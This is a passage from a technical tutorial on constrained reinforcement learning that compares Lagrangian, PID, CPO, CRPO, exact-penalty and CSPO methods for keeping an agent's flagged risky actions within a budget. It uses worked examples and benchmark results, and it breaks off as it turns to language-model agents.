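1. Run the current policy on a batch of tasks and record the reward and cost of every step.
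2. Add up the cost of each task and take the average over the batch.
3. For each action, estimate its reward advantage, which is how much more return the agent gets after this action than it gets on average from the same situation. Estimate its cost advantage in the same way.
4. Combine the two into one score: reward advantage − λ × cost advantage.
5. Update the policy so that actions with a positive score become more likely and actions with a negative score become less likely.
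6. Set λ ← max(0, λ + η(mean cost − d)) and start the next round.

The step size η determines how much λ changes for a given gap between the cost J_C and the budget d. The rule in step 6 follows from the Lagrangian. Raising λ by one unit changes L by −(J_C − d), so L is made smaller by raising λ when the cost is above d and lowering it when the cost is below. The maximum with zero is necessary because a negative λ would reward the agent for flagged actions. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues point out in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that the maximum also limits how much credit the agent can build up by staying under budget.

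Suppose the maintenance agent uses each method half the time. Its average reward is 0.75 and its average cost is 1.5, so the fast method has a reward advantage of 0.15 and a cost advantage of 1.5. At λ = 0.05, the combined score is 0.15 − 0.075 = 0.075, and the fast method becomes more common. At λ = 0.15, the score is −0.075, and it becomes less common. In language-model training, developers often rescale these advantages, which can change how heavily cost counts against reward.

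The estimates in step 3 usually come from a critic, a second network trained to predict future reward or cost. Tessler and colleagues train one critic on the penalised reward, so its predictions go out of date each time λ changes. A separate critic for cost avoids this. Like Roy and colleagues, they discount later costs only in the critic, and calculate the violation in step 6 from the original constraint, using complete runs. If the critic underestimates the cost of late actions, the agent may learn more slowly or learn the wrong behaviour, but λ keeps rising as long as the actual count is over budget.

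The batch average in step 2 is uncertain. If an agent uses the fast method in a third of its tasks, the number of flagged actions per task has a standard deviation of about 1.4. Over 64 tasks, the average will typically be off by about 0.18, which moves the multiplier by about 0.007 when η = 0.04. These errors largely cancel over many rounds, but they are one reason not to make η too large.

### Working the updates by hand

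In this example, η = 0.04, λ starts at 0, and we assume that the agent fully adapts to each value of λ before λ changes again. This is the ideal case for the theory, because the policy adapts as fast as possible relative to λ.

| Round | Price λ | Best response | Mean cost | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | fast | 3 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.08 | fast | 3 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.16 | careful | 0 | 0.12 |
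| 4 | 0.12 | careful | 0 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.08 | fast | 3 | 0.16 |

Round 5 repeats round 2, and from then on the multiplier cycles through 0.08, 0.16 and 0.12. The agent uses the fast method in one of every three rounds. Over a cycle, its average cost is exactly 1 and its average reward is 0.7, the best possible within the budget. No single round has a cost of 1, however, because in each round the agent takes either three flagged actions in every task or none.

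The average comes out right because λ keeps a running total of the excess. As long as λ doesn't hit zero, its value after K rounds is its starting value plus η times the sum of all the differences between mean cost and budget. Rearranging gives

average cost − d = (final λ − initial λ) / (η × K)

In the example, λ never exceeds 0.16, so after 100 rounds the average cost can be at most 0.04 above the budget. The actual average is 1.02, because round 1 was an extra high-cost round before the cycle began. The formula holds however poor the policy is, as long as λ stays bounded.

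With a smaller η, the multiplier varies less, but the agent still switches completely between the two methods. At η = 0.003, the multiplier ends up cycling through 0.099, 0.105 and 0.102, all close to the correct value of 0.1. It also takes longer to get there, needing 17 rounds with the fast method before it first passes 0.1, compared with two rounds at η = 0.04. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) make the same point about slow multipliers in general and propose an update that also reacts to the size and trend of the current violation.

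### When the average is right and the final policy is wrong

Developers normally deploy the policy they have when training stops. In the example, if they stop after a round with the fast method, the deployed agent takes three flagged actions in every task, three times the budget, and keeps doing so because the multiplier no longer changes. If they stop a round later, the agent takes none and works slowly. In both cases, the training log shows an average of about one flagged action per task.

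Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a guarantee of this averaged kind. If the multiplier keeps adjusting and the agent keeps responding to it, the agent's long-run behaviour meets the constraint with probability 1, and its average reward is within ηB²/2 of the best possible. Here B is the largest amount by which the measured quantity can differ from its limit. In the maintenance example B is 2, so the average reward is at most 0.08 below the best possible. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also make clear that stopping the process at some round does not guarantee a policy close to the best one.

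Fixing the penalty at the correct value doesn't help either, because at exactly 0.1 per flagged action the maintenance agent's methods earn the same penalised reward. The same problem arises whenever the best policy within the budget has to randomise. Training with a fixed penalty is an unconstrained problem, so at least one of its best policies never randomises. At the correct λ, that policy ties with the one that is best within the budget, so training on the penalised reward doesn't favour the latter.

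They illustrate this with a patrol task. An agent moves between a base and two regions, must spend at least a third of its time in each region, and should otherwise be at the base. The solution is to choose between the two available moves with equal probability. A weighted reward would give the agent 1 for each step at the base and that region's weight for each step in a region. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the base as often as it can and spends half its time there. If one weight is above 1 and higher than the other, it stays in that region permanently. If both are exactly 1, every behaviour earns the same reward. No choice of weights singles out the solution, even in a task this ordinary.

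Real networks shift gradually from one method to the other, but the problem remains. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues trained the patrol agent in small steps over 400,000 runs, it still switched back and forth. After one multiplier passed the critical value, the policy took about 8,000 more runs to respond, and the multiplier kept rising in the meantime. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports similar oscillations with a standard method on a problem with only two actions.

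The algebra of the maintenance example shows where the oscillation comes from. Let x be the distance of p from one third and y the distance of λ from 0.1. The Lagrangian then simplifies to

L = 0.7 − 3xy

Li and colleagues use an expression of this form to show why the last policy in training may not converge. When x is positive, the agent is over budget and λ rises, and when y is positive, λ is too high and the agent uses the fast method less. Each variable's change depends only on the other's value, so the pair circles the solution instead of moving directly towards it. If both are updated simultaneously with step size α, each step multiplies their combined distance from the solution by √(1 + 9α²). With α = 1/30, the distance grows by 0.5% per step and doubles about every 140 steps, until p or λ reaches the edge of its range. The average over a circle is still close to the solution, but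 Li and colleagues stress that this is of little help for language models, because developers release the last model.

### Mixing policies

One option is to deploy the average itself by saving the policy from every round and picking one at random for each task. Lu and colleagues describe the theory for such mixtures, which get as close as desired to the best return and to the limit if training runs long enough. For the maintenance agent, the mixture uses the fast method in about a third of tasks, as the best policy does.

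Lu and colleagues object that this means storing every policy, and that the constraint holds only on average over the random choice. The storage problem seems smaller to me when there is only one budget. In the example, two snapshots are enough, one with a cost of 3 and one with a cost of 0, used in a ratio of one to two. The developers can measure both costs before they set the ratio. Averaging the networks' parameters to get a single model is not a substitute. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that the theory averages policies, not parameters, and the two averages can behave very differently.

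The other objection matters most if the random choice happens only once. If a company assigns one snapshot to each customer, a third of its customers get an agent that takes three flagged actions in every task. Choosing a snapshot at random for each task avoids this.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues suggest continuing to update the multiplier λ after training. They give the policy the current λ as an extra input and train it to respond well to any value. During use, λ rises and falls with the measured cost, and the agent changes its behaviour accordingly. In a larger patrol task, the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met these requirements. The approach needs a working detector during deployment. It controls the long-run average, so an agent that has been careful for a while can still take flagged actions too often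 for a period. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) also adds a record of the accumulated cost to the agent's input. It adjusts the reward by a bounded amount instead of imposing an infinite penalty once the constraint fails, which makes it possible to prove limits on both lost reward and violations.

### Making the last policy converge

Other researchers change the updates so that the final policy is itself close to the solution. A common way is to pay the agent a small bonus for randomness, measured by the entropy of its choices. With a bonus weight τ, the maintenance agent's best response is no longer all or nothing. It becomes

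p = 1 / (1 + exp((3λ − 0.3)/τ))

and a slightly higher price now leads to slightly fewer fast tasks. With τ = 0.05 and the same η = 0.04 as before, the mean cost in the first seven rounds is 2.99, 2.32, 0.38, 1.17, 0.89, 1.06 and 0.96. It settles at 1 and the price settles at about 0.112, so the developers can stop training and deploy what they have. The bonus must be large enough for the step size, though. In this example the process settles only if η is smaller than τ. In an agent with many tools, a larger bonus also encourages random choices that serve no purpose.

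*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) combines an entropy bonus for the policy with a term that keeps the multiplier from growing too large, and proves that the policies themselves converge to the best policy within the cost limit. Lu and colleagues use similar terms and need fewer assumptions than most earlier work. For example, they don't assume that the agent can start in every possible state. They prove that the number of policy updates grows at most roughly as 1/ε³·⁵ for a target error ε, so halving the error multiplies the bound by about 11. An earlier result in their comparison, which also avoids that assumption, has an exponent of 10, so halving the error multiplies its bound by about 1,000. Fewer updates may be enough in practice. The proofs cover problems with finitely many states and policies built from fixed features, not large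 neural networks.

Optimistic methods reduce the circling by basing each update on a forecast. In a common version, the multiplier update uses twice the current excess minus the previous one. If the excess has fallen from 2 to 1.5, the update uses 1, so the multiplier rises more slowly before the agent overshoots. The policy update uses the same kind of forecast. The 2023 work on last-iterate convergence proves that its optimistic method approaches a solution at a linear rate, meaning that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step.

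Li and colleagues apply the idea to language models that must be helpful while meeting limits on other scores. Such training usually includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which smooths the policy's response to the multiplier much as an entropy bonus does. They argue that standard updates can fail to converge despite this penalty. With their optimistic updates, the last policy converges to the solution if training can set the policy's probabilities freely. For an actual network, they prove only that the policy reaches a neighbourhood of the solution, whose size depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent. If the neighbourhood is wide, the deployed model may still be over budget.

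### Counting only the violations

Convergence of the last policy doesn't limit how many flagged actions the agent takes during training. This hardly matters if the agent trains in an isolated copy of the company's systems, but it does if the agent learns on the live ones. In *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) criticise earlier guarantees for limiting the sum of (cost − d) over all rounds, which lets rounds under budget offset rounds over budget. They instead limit the sum of max(0, cost − d), in which a round under budget counts as zero and can't offset anything.

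Over 300 rounds of the cycle in the worked example, the first sum is zero, because each round that is 2 over budget is followed by two rounds that are 1 under. The second sum is 200, and it grows by 2 with every further cycle. Müller and colleagues prove a bound under which the second sum grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds bring roughly ten times as much total excess. The share of rounds that exceed the budget by any given amount therefore shrinks towards zero, which rules out a permanent cycle like this one.

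Their algorithm gets this result by adding a term to the Lagrangian that penalises large violations more than proportionally. It also needs a policy that the developers already know stays strictly within the budget, and a lower bound on how far within. Training begins by running this policy repeatedly to learn how the environment behaves. Müller and colleagues compare the policy to a race car that stays well within the track but may be very slow. For the maintenance agent, the careful method would work as this policy. The proof applies only to problems small enough to list every state and action, so it doesn't cover an agent that reads and writes text.

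## Keeping the multiplier stable, and the alternatives to it

The plain update makes λ a running total of past violations, so λ reacts late. It is still low when the agent starts to exceed its budget, and it keeps rising while the cost is above the budget, even if the cost is already falling. λ therefore peaks just as the agent gets back within its budget and no longer needs such a large penalty. The agent is then overcautious until enough unused budget has brought λ back down, and the cycle repeats.

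Stooke and colleagues saw this in a simulated four-legged robot, where λ followed the cost about a quarter of a cycle behind. Badly tuned integral controllers, which act only on accumulated error, have the same delay. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) gives another cause. The policy keeps changing during training, so the value of λ needed to hold the cost at the budget changes too, and λ lags behind that value because it is a running total. Its method estimates these disturbances from the cost signal and corrects for them directly.

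### Reacting to the present violation and its trend

Stooke and colleagues replaced the running total with a PID controller, the standard device for holding a temperature or a speed at a set value. The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative. In each round, the training program computes

e = J_C − d

I ← max(0, I + e)

D = max(0, J_C − previous J_C)

λ = max(0, K_P·e + K_I·I + K_D·D)

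Here e is the current violation, I is the running total, and D is the latest rise in cost. The constants K_P, K_I and K_D, called gains, set the weight of each term. When K_P and K_D are zero, the formula reduces to the plain update, with K_I in place of η.

The proportional term raises the multiplier λ as soon as the agent goes over budget and lowers it as soon as the agent is back under. The derivative term raises λ while the cost is climbing, even below the budget. It is zero when the cost is falling, so it never slows an improvement. The integral term is still needed because the other two are zero when the cost holds steady at the budget, and without it λ would then drop to zero.

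Suppose the maintenance agent's budget is 1 flagged action per task, its running total is 2, and its rate of flagged actions rises from 0.2 to 0.8 per task in one round. With K_I = 0.04 and the other gains at 0.1, the total falls to 1.8 and contributes 0.072 to the multiplier. The proportional term subtracts 0.02 because the agent is still under budget, and the derivative term adds 0.06 because the rate rose. The multiplier is therefore 0.112, compared with 0.072 under the plain update. The agent switches methods when the multiplier reaches 0.1, so the derivative term makes it switch in time to stop the rise.

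The proportional term also fixes the circling described earlier, an effect engineers call damping. In that example, the agent's share of fast tasks and the multiplier moved away from the solution, with the distance growing by 0.5% per step. If the multiplier at each step also includes 0.1 times the current excess, the distance instead shrinks by about 1% per step and halves roughly every 70 steps.

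In the robot experiments, adding a proportional term with K_P = 1 removed oscillations at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Across four environments, the proportional term reduced the total excess cost during training for every K_I below 0.1. At higher values, the integral term dominated. Stooke and colleagues raised a limit midway through training, from 10 to 35 in one task, and found that the derivative term slowed the rise in cost and reduced the overshoot. Because the average cost of a batch is noisy, they smoothed the proportional and derivative signals over many rounds.

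The theory is less complete than the experiments. *SPPID* (2026) describes the 2020 rule as heuristic and says it was still unclear how to include a derivative term and prove convergence. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) treats the policy update as a black box and assumes that a higher multiplier leads to a lower violation. That assumption fails when an agent is stuck in a routine that every small change makes worse, and no choice of gains will help it.

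Damping can also fail when conditions drift. *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (2026) studied a slowly changing environment in which the plain multiplier swung so widely that it spent a quarter of the time at its minimum of zero. PID recovered only between a fifth and a quarter of the loss. Handling several budgets at once is even harder. *LOCU* (2026) tested PID with multiple constraints and found relatively stable tracking only in a narrow range of settings, around K_I = 0.001.

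### Scale, start value, learning rate and cap

The right value of the multiplier λ depends on the units of the reward. If all of the maintenance agent's rewards are made ten times larger, the λ at which it switches methods rises from 0.1 to 1. With η = 0.04 and λ starting at zero, the plain update then takes 13 rounds instead of two to pass the switching point. To keep training the same, all the gains have to grow by the same factor as the rewards.

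Stooke and colleagues avoid this by balancing the gradients, which are the directions in which the policy's parameters should move to raise the return or the cost. They multiply the cost gradient by

β = length of the reward gradient / length of the cost gradient

so that reward and cost pull equally hard at λ = 1. Without this step, changing the reward scale by a factor of ten altered the whole course of training. With it, the curves were nearly identical for rewards a hundred times apart. The price per flagged action is then λβ, not λ, so developers who want to read the multiplier as a trade-off have to log both numbers.

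A large λ also makes the combined gradient large, which can destabilise the policy. Dividing the gradient by 1 + λ prevents this. At λ = 9, the reward gets a weight of 0.1 and the cost a weight of 0.9, and the step stays about the same size.

Even with balanced gradients, the right value of λ may be far from the obvious start value of 1. Spoor and colleagues balanced the gradients in all their runs, and the best fixed multipliers still ranged from 0.07 to 7.95. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) varied the start value of a plain multiplier. High values often led to policies that stayed overcautious, and low ones could lead to long violations or oscillating costs. Starting at zero is risky because the first rounds are then ordinary training with no penalty on flagged actions, and the agent has to unlearn whatever habits it picks up.

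The learning rate of the multiplier involves a similar trade-off. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that a multiplier that reacts too slowly leads to violations, while one that reacts too aggressively makes the policy overly conservative. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that training is sensitive to the ratio between the policy's step size and the multiplier's, so changing one usually means retuning the other. When Stooke and colleagues raised K_I in steps on a hard task, the oscillations became shorter and smaller and finally disappeared. But the return also fell, because λ jumped between extremes from one round to the next and the agent had little time to learn its task. A moderate K_I with a proportional term kept λ steadier and gave higher returns.

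A cap on λ protects training when no policy can meet the budget. But if the cap is below the value of λ needed to meet the budget, the method becomes a fixed penalty that is too small. With a cap of 0.08, the maintenance agent would use the fast method every time, taking three flagged actions per task, and λ would stay at the cap.

Developers should cap the running total as well as the multiplier λ. Suppose the agent is slow to learn and spends 50 rounds at three flagged actions per task. The total reaches 100, which at K_I = 0.04 raises λ to 4, forty times the value needed. Even if the agent then takes no flagged actions, λ takes almost 100 more rounds to fall to 0.1. Capping only λ doesn't remove this delay, because the total keeps growing after λ reaches its cap.

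### Reading the training curves

Most of these problems show up in plots of cost, return and λ over the course of training.

| What the curves show | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and λ rise and fall in waves, with λ a quarter of a cycle behind | λ depends only on the running total | Add a proportional term or raise K_P |
| Cost stays over budget while λ climbs slowly and steadily | The learning rate or start value is too low for the reward scale | Balance the gradients, then raise K_I |
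| λ sits at its cap, and cost has stopped falling | The cap is too low, or no policy that training can find fits the budget | Train briefly on cost alone to see how low it can go |
| λ jumps between zero and very high values, and return is poor | The learning rate is too high, or the batches are too small | Lower K_I, smooth the cost, use larger batches |
| Cost is far below budget, return is poor, and λ is high but falling | The start value was too high, or the total grew during a long violation | Lower the start value and cap the total |
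| λ stays at zero with cost below budget | The budget has no effect | Check whether the limit is lower than the agent's normal rate |

Training an agent on cost alone helps distinguish a tuning problem from a budget that can't be met. If an agent with no task reward still averages 0.8 flagged actions because of false alarms, no multiplier will get an agent that also does its task down to a budget of 0.5.

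### What 2,480 training runs found

Spoor and colleagues carried out the most thorough comparison of update rules in the literature covered here. They used eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used suite of simulated robots. In four, a small robot has to navigate or push objects while avoiding hazards. In the other four, a legged robot has to move forward as fast as it can without exceeding a speed limit.

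To draw the frontiers, the curves of best return against cost mentioned earlier, they trained ten agents from different random starting points for each task and each of the 25 fixed multipliers. They then picked two budgets per task and, for each budget, trained ten agents of each of three kinds: those using the fixed multiplier that looked best on the frontier, those using the plain gradient update and those using PID. In total, this took 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each, or about 57,000 hours on a single processor core.

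No update rule was best in all 16 combinations of task and budget. The gradient update was best in seven, PID in six and the fixed multiplier in two, where the best rule is the one with the highest average return among those that stayed within budget. In the remaining combination, all three exceeded the budget. The gradient update exceeded the budget on average in four combinations, by at most 11%. PID exceeded it in seven, once by 175%. Two of the eight tasks show how much the results depended on the budget. Each cell gives the average return, then the average cost.

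| Task and budget | Best fixed λ | Gradient update | PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, 10 | 5.8 at 8.5 | 6.6 at 9.1 | 22.3 at 27.5 |
| PointGoal1, 25 | 23.8 at 25.5 | 22.8 at 25.5 | 24.7 at 30.8 |
| Hopper, 25 | 1,292 at 6.3 | 1,683 at 24.5 | 1,444 at 26.6 |
| Hopper, 400 | 1,980 at 428.9 | 1,683 at 357.8 | 1,713 at 347.5 |

On PointGoal1 with a budget of 10, PID's return is more than three times the gradient update's, but its cost is almost three times the budget. Ranking the rules by return alone would therefore put them in the wrong order.

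The settings explain much of this failure. Spoor and colleagues ran PID with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and K_D at zero, and started λ at 1. The best fixed multiplier for this budget was 4.67. A run had 1,750 rounds, and an excess of 17.5 in every round would have raised λ by only about 3, so λ was probably still too low when training ended. With K_P at 0.0001, the same excess adds less than 0.002 to λ, so the proportional term had almost no effect. Stooke and colleagues had used 0.25 and 1. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about well-tuned PID. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one setting, which they describe as the most common in practice. The result is still useful, because many developers will start from the same defaults.

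Belouadah and colleagues also tested PID on PointGoal1, with a budget of 25, and measured a return of 6.4 at a cost of 25.1. Spoor and colleagues had measured a return of 24.7 at a cost of 30.8. The studies differ in network size and training length, among other things. Results this different mean that PID needs tuning on the task at hand. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, write that PID frequently fails to beat the plain update in practice, but they cite earlier work for this and report no new test.

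### Using the frontier to choose a budget

When choosing a budget, the slope of the frontier matters more than the size of the number. In PointGoal1, lowering the budget from 25 to 10 reduced the gradient-trained agent's return by 71%. In Hopper, lowering it from 400 to 25 caused no measurable loss of return, even though this was a much larger cut, by a factor of 16 rather than 2.5.

Hopper's frontier is steep below a cost of about 25, much flatter from there to about 300, and steep again above that. A developer considering a budget of 200 could lower it most of the way to 25 with little loss of reward, and should probably do so. Below 25, every further reduction sacrifices much more reward and needs to be justified by the harm it avoids. In the PointButton1 task, the slope hardly changes, so the curve gives no reason to prefer one budget to another.

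Developers still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. A steep frontier means that tightening the limit on flagged actions sharply reduces task performance, and they may decide that the added safety is worth the loss. But they can no longer pick a round number for the limit and assume that a slightly stricter one would have given about the same performance.

Few teams can train a large agent 250 times to draw such a curve, but a rough version needs only a few runs. Mixing two trained policies gives any point on the straight line between them, so two measured points set a lower estimate of the best return achievable at any cost in between. In PointGoal1, using the gradient-trained agents for budgets of 10 and 25 equally often would give a return of about 14.7 at a cost of about 17.3. If a new agent trained for a budget of 17 gets a much lower return than that, something is wrong with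 its training.

A frontier drawn this way depends on the training method as well as the task. Spoor and colleagues usually train with PPO, which limits how far each update can move the policy. In a preliminary test on one task, they instead used SAC, which reuses old experience. The curve had a different shape, and PPO offered the better trade-off. Results also varied widely between runs. The gradient-trained agents for PointGoal1 averaged a cost of 9.1 against a budget of 10, with a standard deviation of 2.5. If costs roughly follow a bell curve, about a third of the individual runs were over budget. Spoor and colleagues recommend comparing algorithms on each task at two limits, one where the frontier is steep and one where it is flat, such as 15 and 40 for PointGoal1.

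### Solving for the limit in every update

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), from 2017, doesn't carry a multiplier from one round to the next. For each update, it solves a small optimisation problem. Let g be the gradient of the return, a the gradient of the cost, and Δ the change to the network's parameters. CPO looks for the Δ that maximises

g·Δ, subject to (J_C − d) + a·Δ ≤ 0 and ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ

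The left-hand condition keeps the predicted cost within the budget. The right-hand condition defines the trust region, the area around the current policy where these predictions are reliable. H measures how strongly a change in the parameters affects the agent's behaviour. If no step in this region can bring the cost within the budget, CPO ignores the reward and takes the step that lowers the cost fastest.

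Suppose the maintenance agent uses the fast method half the time, and each update may change that share by at most 0.05. Its cost is 1.5, and no single update can bring it down to the budget of 1. CPO therefore lowers the share to 0.45, then 0.40, then 0.35. From there, one more update can meet the budget, so CPO lowers the share to one third. The share then stays there instead of oscillating, because no multiplier builds up across updates.

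The example makes CPO look better than it would in practice, because cost here is exactly proportional to the share of fast tasks. In a neural network, both gradients are noisy estimates and the straight-line prediction is only approximate, so an update can still end up over budget. CPO also has to solve equations involving H, which has as many rows as the network has parameters. Even solving them approximately makes each update take much more computation than an ordinary gradient step. However, CPO is designed to keep the agent within the limit during training as well as at the end, which is an advantage when the agent learns on live systems.

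*Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (Cao, Borrelli and Joa, 2025) goes further in keeping the policy within the limit. The method starts from a policy known to be safe. It tests recent candidate updates on a set of safety-critical scenarios, then combines them into the update that is closest to the desired one and keeps every safety measure within its limit. If the resulting policy fails the scenarios, the method repeats the step more cautiously. Under smoothness assumptions, every policy produced during training remains safe on the scenarios tested. The optimisation problem grows with the number of stored updates and not with the size of the network, which is attractive for large models. So far, Cao and colleagues have shown the method only on a small regression task and a simple control task.

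### Safety Gym, and what later tests found

In 2019, Ray and colleagues compared CPO with Lagrangian versions of two standard algorithms on the Safety Gym robots, and the Lagrangian versions did better. OpenAI called this surprising and wrote that it overturned an earlier result in the field. Joshua Achiam, a co-author of the 2017 paper on CPO, contributed to the shift away from it by co-authoring the 2019 comparison and the 2020 paper on PID.

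Later tests mostly support the 2019 finding. Belouadah and colleagues compared twelve methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five runs each and a budget of 25. On a task where a car-like robot has to drive to buttons and press them, CPO averaged a cost of 33.3 and the plain multiplier 25.8. On PointGoal1, the costs were 26.9 and 22.0. On two walking tasks, however, CPO stayed well within the budget, at 19.6 and 18.3, and its reward was only slightly lower than the plain multiplier's. CPO is designed to keep the policy within the budget at every update, but its final policy didn't reliably meet the budget.

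PID was just as uneven in these tests. On the HalfCheetah running task, it scored 2,798 against 1,841 for the plain multiplier, and both stayed within budget. In CarGoal, a navigation task, PID scored 6.2 and stayed just within budget, while the plain multiplier scored 27.7 and went slightly over. A conclusion about PID drawn from either task alone would have been wrong for the other.

### Switching between reward and cost

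Xu and colleagues introduced CRPO in 2021. Cao and colleagues describe it as alternating between maximising reward and minimising cost. If the measured cost exceeds the budget by more than a small tolerance, the next update lowers the cost and ignores the reward. Otherwise, the update raises the reward and ignores the cost. CRPO has no multiplier and no optimisation problem to solve.

With steps of 0.05 and no tolerance, the maintenance agent's share would fall from 0.5 to 0.3, then alternate between 0.35 and 0.3. Its cost would alternate between 1.05 and 0.9, within one step of the budget, and smaller steps would bring it closer.

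This method is attractive because it is simple. It has no multiplier to initialise or cap, and the scales of reward and cost don't have to match, since the two never appear in the same update. But the method makes a yes-or-no decision from a noisy cost estimate. With the typical error of 0.18 calculated earlier for 64 tasks, an agent whose true cost is 1.05 would appear within budget in roughly two rounds out of five. Large steps are also a problem, because an update that ignores the reward can undo useful skills along with risky ones.

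### Penalties that act only above the budget

An ordinary fixed penalty charges for every flagged action. An exact penalty charges only for the part of the average cost that exceeds the budget:

maximise J_R − κ·max(0, J_C − d)

For the maintenance agent, this is 0.6 + 0.3p − κ·max(0, 3p − 1). Up to a share of one third, using the fast method more often adds reward without a penalty. Beyond that, each further increase in p adds 0.3 times that increase and subtracts 3κ times it, so the best share is exactly one third whenever κ is above 0.1. No weight on an ordinary penalty could single out this mixture.

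The weight κ has to be higher than the right Lagrange multiplier, but developers don't need to know the multiplier's exact value. If they know one policy that is strictly within the budget, they can calculate how high a κ is sure to be enough. They divide the most return that any policy could gain over the known policy by the budget the known policy leaves unused, and any κ above the result will work. No policy could gain more than 0.3 over the careful method, which leaves one flagged action per task unused, so any κ above 0.3 is enough.

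The maximum in this penalty has to apply to the average cost of the whole batch. An easy mistake is to apply it to each task and then take the average. The code then penalises every fast task for two excess flags, and with κ above 0.15 the agent never uses the fast method. This enforces a limit on every task, when the intended limit is on the average.

A very large κ is not a safe default either. The penalty switches on at full strength as soon as the agent goes over budget, so small errors in the measured cost produce large, erratic updates. Belouadah and colleagues make this criticism of P3O, an exact-penalty method that Zhang, Shen and colleagues introduced in 2022. A squared penalty is gentler near the budget, but with a finite weight it always leaves some excess. With (κ/2)·max(0, J_C − d)² and κ = 1, the maintenance agent would settle at 1.1 flagged actions per task.

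The augmented Lagrangian method, which is decades old, removes that remaining excess by combining a squared penalty with a multiplier. The penalty responds at once, and the multiplier slowly adds the rest of the weight needed against flagged actions. Zhang and colleagues use the method where each situation has its own multiplier and where delays and overshoot spread from one situation to similar ones. Stooke and colleagues point out that a squared penalty damps oscillations in much the same way as their proportional term. The main practical difference is that their term leaves the policy's objective unchanged.

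### Scaling the correction to the constraint

These corrections depend on how far the agent is over budget, but not on how easily its cost changes. If a tiny change to the network removes a flagged action from most tasks, a strong correction overshoots. If the cost hardly responds, the same correction achieves little. Constraint-sensitive policy optimisation (CSPO), the method of Belouadah and colleagues, takes this into account. During a policy update, it uses the price

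λ + α·max(0, J_C − d) / (‖a‖² + ε)

where ‖a‖ is the length of the cost gradient, ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and α is the fraction of the violation to remove. The formula comes from asking for the smallest change to the parameters that would bring the cost back to the budget, if cost responded in a straight line. Within the budget, the extra term is zero, so it doesn't change which policies count as solutions. The multiplier λ follows the plain update in the background.

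When half of the maintenance agent's tasks are fast, its cost is 0.5 over budget and the cost gradient is 3. With α = 0.3 and a full step, the correction lowers the share of fast tasks by 0.05, which reduces the cost by 0.15 and so removes 30% of the excess. If cost responded only a tenth as strongly to the share of fast tasks, the correction would change that share ten times as much and still remove 30% of the excess.

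CSPO brought the cost back within budget faster than the plain multiplier on all nine test tasks. On PointGoal1 it needed 3.1 rounds on average, against 7.1 for the plain multiplier and 6.5 for PID. On the Ant walking task it needed 5.2, against 14.0 and 8.9. An augmented Lagrangian method was faster than CSPO on three of the tasks. On PointGoal1, CSPO had a slightly higher return than the plain multiplier (23.8 against 21.8), at a slightly higher cost (23.7 against 22.0). On HalfCheetah, however, its return was 2,008, well below PID's 2,798.

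These results come from the CSPO developers' own tests, with α chosen separately for walking (0.85) and navigation (0.3), so independent results may be less favourable. The CSPO paper also concedes that the method needs accurate estimates of the cost gradient, which are hard to get when costs are sparse. This is a serious limitation for flagged actions, because an agent with a budget of one per hundred tasks may produce a batch without any, and such a batch contains almost no information about how to reduce them.

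### Which method to use

For a single average budget, a multiplier with a proportional term is the sensible place to start. It adds a line or two to the plain update and works with any standard algorithm, and developers can remove the term to recover the plain update if it doesn't help. They should balance the gradients, smooth the measured cost, and compare the result with the plain update at two budgets, one on a steep part of the frontier and one on a flat part. A rule that does better at only one of them isn't yet a safe choice if the budget may change later. The derivative term is worth adding when overshoot during training does real damage.

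If the cost still swings after tuning, the choice of another method depends on what the developers can measure. If flags are frequent and the cost gradient is reliable, CSPO or an augmented Lagrangian should shorten the violations. If flags are rare but the developers know a policy that stays inside the budget, an exact penalty is simpler, because they can use that policy to set a large enough penalty weight. Switching between updates that raise reward and updates that lower cost suits cases where nobody can put the two on a common scale and large batches make the average cost precise. CPO and projection methods are worth the extra computation mainly when the agent trains on live systems and every intermediate policy has to be acceptable. With any method, the developers should discard results whose cost is over budget before comparing returns.

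## Training language-model agents under a budget

When a language model does the maintenance agent's job, each action is text. The model writes some reasoning and a command, a program runs the command, and the model reads the result before writing the next one. A single task can take hundreds of these steps. The constraint is still E[C] ≤ d, and the penalty for a flagged action still rises when the agent is over budget, but the cost is harder to measure and to learn from. A simulator can record exactly when a robot enters a forbidden area, while a detector has to classify commands as risky or not from text. Risky commands may also be far rarer than the hazards in robot benchmarks, where Ray and colleagues allowed 25 costly steps per task. In addition, a popular way of training language models compares several attempts at the same task instead of using a critic, the network that predicts future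 reward and cost.

### A cost model for chat replies

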